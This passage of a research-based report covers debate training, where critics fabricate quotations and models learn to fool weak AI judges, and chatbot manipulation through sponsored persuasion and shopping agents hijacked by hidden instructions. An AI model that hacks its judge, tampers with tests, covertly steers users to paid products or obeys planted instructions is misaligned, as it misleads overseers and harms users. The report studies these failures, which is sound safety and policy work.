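The two teams explain the spurious objections differently. Wells and colleagues blame their rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection, never reward it for honesty, and give it the last word. They suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Kenton and colleagues blame the task, because the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and had little left to learn. They think this is why Wells's team limited it to 768 tokens (somewhat under 600 words) per turn. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models.

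The rules can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic was rewarded in the same way and spoke last in the main experiment, yet its judge remained reliable. The word limit seems at least as important as the difficulty of the problems, since DeepMind's critic dominated when there was no limit. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic has to be trained alongside the model it criticizes. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by having a model write many versions and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Where this led to judge hacking, more rounds of debate reduced it, but choosing the best critiques as well as the best solutions made no measurable difference. If that holds generally, the benefit comes from criticism itself rather than from rivalry between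 two improving opponents. But DeepMind's preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without any critic. The methods may explain the difference. Picking the best of several attempts can only find tricks that the model already sometimes uses, while training can develop new ones that a fixed critic never learns to answer.

### Weaker judges and better ones

To see what happens when the judge is even weaker relative to the debaters, Kenton and colleagues removed its private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The model without a critic hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy was nearly as high as the normal judge's had been in debates without a reply. The reply didn't help the normal judge, because its performance was already holding up.

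In debates before the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. The generator answered with accusations and capital letters. The judge still examined the mathematical details more closely when it read a reply, perhaps because it then had two confident but incompatible accounts.

A separate test suggests that the critic's main difficulty is convincing the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it directly for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may be too erratic for the critic to learn from, or it may too rarely change its initial assessment.

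Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang tested whether the gap between the two or the judge's own quality matters more, using 12 pairings of models and judges, again without critics. In one comparison, a judge with six times as many parameters as its model was accepting, after about 26 steps, half of the wrong answers it would once have rejected. A better judge, with only five times as many parameters as its model, took about 90 steps to reach that point. The first judge had the larger lead over its model, so the lead can't explain why it began accepting wrong answers sooner.

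Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less. There are too few pairings to separate the two explanations statistically, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, whereas supervisors worry about judges that are smaller. A judge's size also did not reliably indicate its quality. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of errors they had at first rejected but later accepted ranged from 37 to 85 percent, depending on the model family.

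### Errors that every judge shares

A judge's random errors are a smaller problem for training than predictable ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats human judgment as a source of answers that can be both noisy and systematically wrong. Asking repeatedly removes the noise but not the systematic error. DeepMind's eight votes all come from one model, so combining them evens out its random variation but not its bias toward long critiques.

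Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer an argument toward the judge's blind spots. The talk proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy, which helps if their errors are fairly unrelated but can make matters worse if they share a bias. Voudouris followed the talk in June 2026 with a paper, written with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, titled *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols: A Call for Solutions*.

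When each juror is usually wrong, a majority vote is wrong even more often. A jury therefore protects against tricks that fool only a few jurors but makes tricks that fool most of them more effective, and a debater trained to win over a jury will keep the tricks that fool most jurors. Earlier tests of human juries used debaters who had never trained against a jury, so they can't show how much protection would remain after such training.

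Another problem with AI juries is that their members make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury of small language models was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge. Carro and colleagues tried seven panel methods, and in all of them AI judges with an assigned false belief became 2 to 13 points less accurate after reading a debate, though not all of these drops were statistically significant. The judges formed these opinions before consulting one another, so a later vote would count the same error several times.

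### Questions without an answer key

Debate training is meant for tasks such as open-ended research, summaries of very long documents and choices between competing values, where nobody can look up the right answer. DeepMind and Wells's team tested it on mathematics because they needed known answers to measure hacking. Success in mathematics may not carry over to these tasks, because a judge can redo a doubtful calculation but can only compare a doubtful interpretation of experimental results with other interpretations. Kenton and colleagues expect flattering or merely plausible arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on open-ended questions.

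The answer key also helped the researchers design the debate. Without it, they could still have seen that the critic was winning nearly everything, but they needed it to confirm that accuracy held up under a 150-word limit. On a question of research strategy, with no answer key, the right limit might be 50 words or 1,000, and researchers might not notice a bad choice.

Tricks for winning over a judge also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills do. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of the problems, those rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practiced, while those rewarded by the judge showed a smaller drop in reward. They suggest that a judge's weakness may be the same on every question, while each piece of mathematics has to be learned separately. A few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could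 therefore teach a model habits it uses everywhere. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry most about this kind of spread. For example, a coding model that earns rewards by tampering with its tests might come to act more generally as though the ends justify the means.

Mathematics may have been the harder case in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, but a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. So even after finding an error, the judge had to work out the answer alone. If the task were to assess an argument, an error the critic pointed out could count directly against it.

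To study questions without checkable answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose training with small models and treating the verdicts of a more capable judge, kept out of the training, as the correct answers. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge used in training, but not those that fool both judges.

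## Can competition protect people from manipulation by AI systems?

Researchers can catch a model fooling its judge by comparing the judge's verdicts with known answers, but someone who asks a chatbot which credit card to get has no known answer to check the advice against. The chatbot can manipulate that person, which means influencing the choice in a way that would stop working if the person understood it. For instance, it might hide that a bank paid for the recommendation. Some people trust competition between companies to prevent this, and others want rules against it.

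### More speech or more rules

Justice Louis Brandeis gave the best-known defense of competition between speakers in *Whitney v. California*, a 1927 US Supreme Court case. If there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, he wrote, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence." AI makes that remedy easy to apply, because a second chatbot can check the first within seconds. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, a second AI more than reversed the effect of one that had promoted a conspiracy theory. Users can also leave a provider that misleads them. In the model by Collina and colleagues, competition for those users is enough to produce good advice, as long as the providers' biases offset each other.

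Rules also require someone to decide what counts as manipulation, and governments have interests of their own. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in AI systems that answer questions, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). An agency with power over such bias could use that power to push companies toward the governing party's views.

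The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, by contrast, argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competition itself produces manipulation. If people have a weakness that a firm can profit from, some firm will exploit it, and firms that refuse will lose business. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about shopping chatbots and suggests that protecting users may require separating recommendations from commercial goals, independent audits, or limits on persuasive techniques.

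Brandeis's remedy of more speech works only if some speaker has a reason to expose the falsehood, and Akerlof and Shiller describe markets where no firm has one. So they can both be right, about different kinds of manipulation.

### How assistants carry advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to the company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

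ChatGPT shows ads on its free plan and its cheapest paid one. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads never influence answers, that it labels ads and keeps them separate from answers, and that advertisers cannot see conversations. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's reactions to earlier ads. During the test, it kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. OpenAI has also said that users may soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying. Such an ad would be the kind of advocate that was so persuasive in the experiments.

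Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of formats that place ads closer to the answer in AI Mode, its conversational search. One format puts a paid product into a list of recommendations, such as the best apps for learning a language. Browser Media's *Ads in AI Mode and GML 2026 highlights* reports that the ad carries a "Sponsored" label and a note about the product written by Google's model, Gemini. According to Google, businesses can also send a special offer to a shopper who is ready to buy, without giving it to other shoppers. Rivals can hardly respond to such an offer because only that shopper sees it.

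Anthropic has made the absence of ads a selling point. In February 2026, it promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep Claude free of ads and sponsored links. Users who object to advertising can switch to Claude or pay for a ChatGPT plan without ads. Competition is working here much as its defenders predict, because one company earns its money differently from the others and gains by saying so.

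### Labels on paid recommendations

With disclosure, listeners know which advocate has been paid. Salvi and colleagues tested how much that helps by asking 2,012 American readers to choose an e-book from a large catalog. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

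| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. The persuasive chatbot persuaded about half of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book with the search engine to choose a sponsored one. The warning and labels reduced the chatbot's success by 5.7 points, but this could be due to chance, and the true effect could be anything from nothing to a drop of about 12 points.

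The chatbots' methods help explain why. Besides praising the sponsored books, they added caveats to unsponsored books much more often (a gap of 55 percentage points) and gave more of them perfunctory descriptions (a gap of 42 points). These two tactics were the strongest predictors of a participant choosing a sponsored book. A label on the sponsored book doesn't show that the chatbot has also slanted its descriptions of the others.

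A second chatbot with nothing to sell could describe the neglected books fairly. The experiment didn't test this, because Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere. The results therefore show how a persuasive chatbot affects people who hear only one advocate.

The results don't show that the participants were worse off. Given the choice between their book and a dollar, people in the persuasion groups kept the book about as often as the others. But around two thirds of all participants took the dollar, so most cared little about which book they got. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book was about five percentage points lower.

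By OpenAI's description, its ads resemble the cases in the two rows of the table where the system only chose what to list first. Google's sponsored list entries include a note from the same model that writes the answer, so they come closer to persuasion. Whether the company has told the model to favor anyone matters most, but users can't see those instructions. Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many participants in their study said the AI had influenced their decisions. A company that keeps its ads separate therefore needs some way to prove it, such as an outside audit of the model's instructions.

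### Warnings about bias

A warning can make listeners more skeptical of everything a chatbot tells them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party's sources. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

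Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The share of people who fully reversed their view was 34 percent without a warning and 22 percent with the strongest one. Participants who read that warning wrote more and argued back more, so they hadn't simply stopped listening.

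If the economists are right, the warning left people less well informed. It might have protected them from a misleading chatbot, but DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test one. Suppose honest and misleading conversations change people's beliefs by the same amount, and a warning reduces both effects by the same proportion. The warning then improves beliefs on balance only if the chatbot misleads people in more than half of its conversations.

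Rivals can also abuse warnings. A campaign that can't rebut an accurate chatbot can warn that it is partisan, and the experiment suggests this works with both Democrats and Republicans. The correcting AI in Costello's study was more useful because it followed a warning with rebuttals of specific claims.

### Shopping agents that read the sales pitch

People could have personal AI agents deal with sellers for them, rather than becoming more skeptical themselves. An agent can compare more offers than a person would, and it has no vanity for sellers to appeal to. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested such agents in simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to question AI agents representing the businesses and find the cheapest restaurant or contractor that met all the customer's requirements.

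When the agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced what customers gained by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. A business could therefore gain 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from any improvement to its offer, so this kind of competition does little for the customer.

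Bansal and colleagues also had businesses cheat by inventing awards and reviews, spreading scare stories about competitors, or hiding instructions to the agents in the business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. Hidden instructions often got GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business. A good agent may protect its user better than the user could, but a poor one exposes its user to attacks that wouldn't work on a person.

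In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied how AI agents choose among eight products on a shopping page. Unlike many of Salvi's human readers, the agents penalized paid placement. A "Sponsored" tag cut a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent, depending on the model. But when another AI rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features, the product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, and in one case by almost 24.

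Those models date from 2025, but two papers from 2026 also find weaknesses. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* examines services such as car repair, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. In repeated dealings, AI sellers got away with widespread fraud because AI buyers looked mostly at prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* had AI agents trade in auctions that economists have long run with people, and prices settled at the competitive level less reliably than in the human auctions.

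An agent also has to work for its user. If the company behind it earns commissions from sellers, the agent becomes one more advocate for them. New York regulators are asking who pays for AI assistants' recommendations of credit cards and bank accounts, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026).

### Evaluations that users can act on

Independent tests could show users which agents to trust. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that would show how each shopping agent responds to price, ratings, sponsorship and position on the page. The market theorems assume that users know an adviser's policy, and these dashboards would give them some of that knowledge.

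Such information can go out of date quickly, so evaluators would have to test every update. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row when Google replaced a preview version with the official release.

Sellers also have a reason to influence an evaluator that people trust. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, even though researchers assigned the badges at random. Many real reviewers earn money from the products they review. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, describes an analysis of 106,758 citations in AI answers. About a quarter of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or other paid ties. The study's author sells article placements and so has an interest in making such pages look influential.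 If the figure is roughly right, even an assistant without ads can pass on paid opinions.

### Letting companies test each other's products

Competitors have a stronger reason than any reviewer to look for a product's faults. But in the drug market Gentzkow and Kamenica describe, competition kept consumers ignorant when each firm could test only its own drug. Blocking mergers to preserve the number of competitors therefore isn't enough to protect listeners. The competitors also need to be able to examine each other.

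The law mostly allows companies to publicly compare their products with competitors'. The FTC has encouraged truthful advertising that names competitors since 1979, and EU law permits comparisons that are objective and verifiable. American companies can also sue competitors for false advertising under the Lanham Act, but consumers cannot. To compare AI assistants, a company would need to question a rival's model thousands of times and publish the results, which contracts can prevent. Some database companies' licenses forbid customers to publish performance tests. If chatbots' terms of use had a similar clause, each company could report only on its own model.

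Testing by rivals can fail to expose manipulation. A competitor will publish only the tests it wins and will ignore faults that its own model shares. An assistant that adapts to each user's history may also behave differently with a tester's new account.

### Switching, and taking your data along

Easy switching strengthens a user's threat to leave. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have given a company and take it to another company. A user with two years of conversations in one assistant would then not have to start from nothing with a new one.

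Being able to switch chatbots protects people only if they know they have a reason to leave. In Salvi's experiment, fewer than a quarter of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and chatbot users were more satisfied than people who used the search engine. If such users could switch freely, they might well choose the persuasive chatbot.

Moving the data also carries a risk, because a long record of someone's plans and worries can help a dishonest assistant find what will sway them, even though it also helps an honest one give good advice. Tailoring the pitch to the reader was the third-strongest predictor of success for Salvi's chatbots. Just knowing that switching is easy might also make users less careful, as the appearance of competition did with the buyers studied by Penczynski and colleagues.

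### What the law forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To be banned, the technique must also distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

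The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, and the AI Act exempts ordinary advertising that complies with other laws. The act's ban on manipulation also requires significant harm, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that secretly steers someone to a different seven-dollar e-book, though it might cover one that steers a retiree into a ruinous investment.

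Consumer law sets a lower bar. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements and omissions that would change a purchase decision. It also specifically bans showing search results without disclosing paid placement. ChatGPT's ads reached 31 European countries in late August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), so these rules now apply to a very large AI advertiser. In the United States, the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, including omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important to the decision.

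Both bodies of law work best against false statements and undisclosed payments. Salvi's chatbots rarely needed false statements, and outright fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. Disclosing the payment, which would have satisfied much of the law, barely changed what people chose.

Most enforcement has relied on laws other than the AI Act's ban on manipulation. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists a €5 million Italian privacy fine against the companion chatbot Replika, settlements in five wrongful-death cases, and a 67-page complaint to the FTC, none of which rests on that ban. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. An early FTC case about AI, against the company DoNotPay, concerned exaggerated claims about what its "robot lawyer" could do, not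 what the chatbot told its users.

Consumer law mostly doesn't cover campaign chatbots because they aren't selling anything. In the United States, constitutional protection of political speech also makes rules against misleading campaign messages hard to defend in court. Voters there have to depend largely on the remedy Brandeis recommended, which was more speech.

### What no rival will expose

Rules are most needed where a competitor would gain no customers by exposing a trick. Hidden fees are one example, since customers who learn of them may stay with the same seller and avoid the extras. Requiring every seller to show the full price removes the problem without requiring any one seller to act against its own interest.

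A bias that all providers share is harder to see. Anthropic gains by criticizing ads in chatbots only while Claude carries none. If every major assistant depended on advertising, none would profit from warning users that assistants encourage them to buy too much. A law could require all providers to separate the system that writes answers from the one that sells ads, and require audits to check that they do.

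Because conversations with chatbots are private, a competitor eager to expose a manipulative one might never see what it told anyone. A rule can make competition work better by giving auditors and researchers access to the model's instructions and to records of its conversations, with personal details removed. Competitors and journalists could then use the auditors' published findings. Salvi and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly audit these systems without this kind of access.

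Some users wouldn't leave a manipulative AI system even if they knew it was manipulating them. A lonely person may value a companion chatbot that discourages them from logging off, and a child may not understand a warning about the chatbot. Competing companies can win such users most easily by holding their attention even better. More competition would then make the manipulation worse, and a company could stop without losing users to its competitors only if a rule bound all of them.
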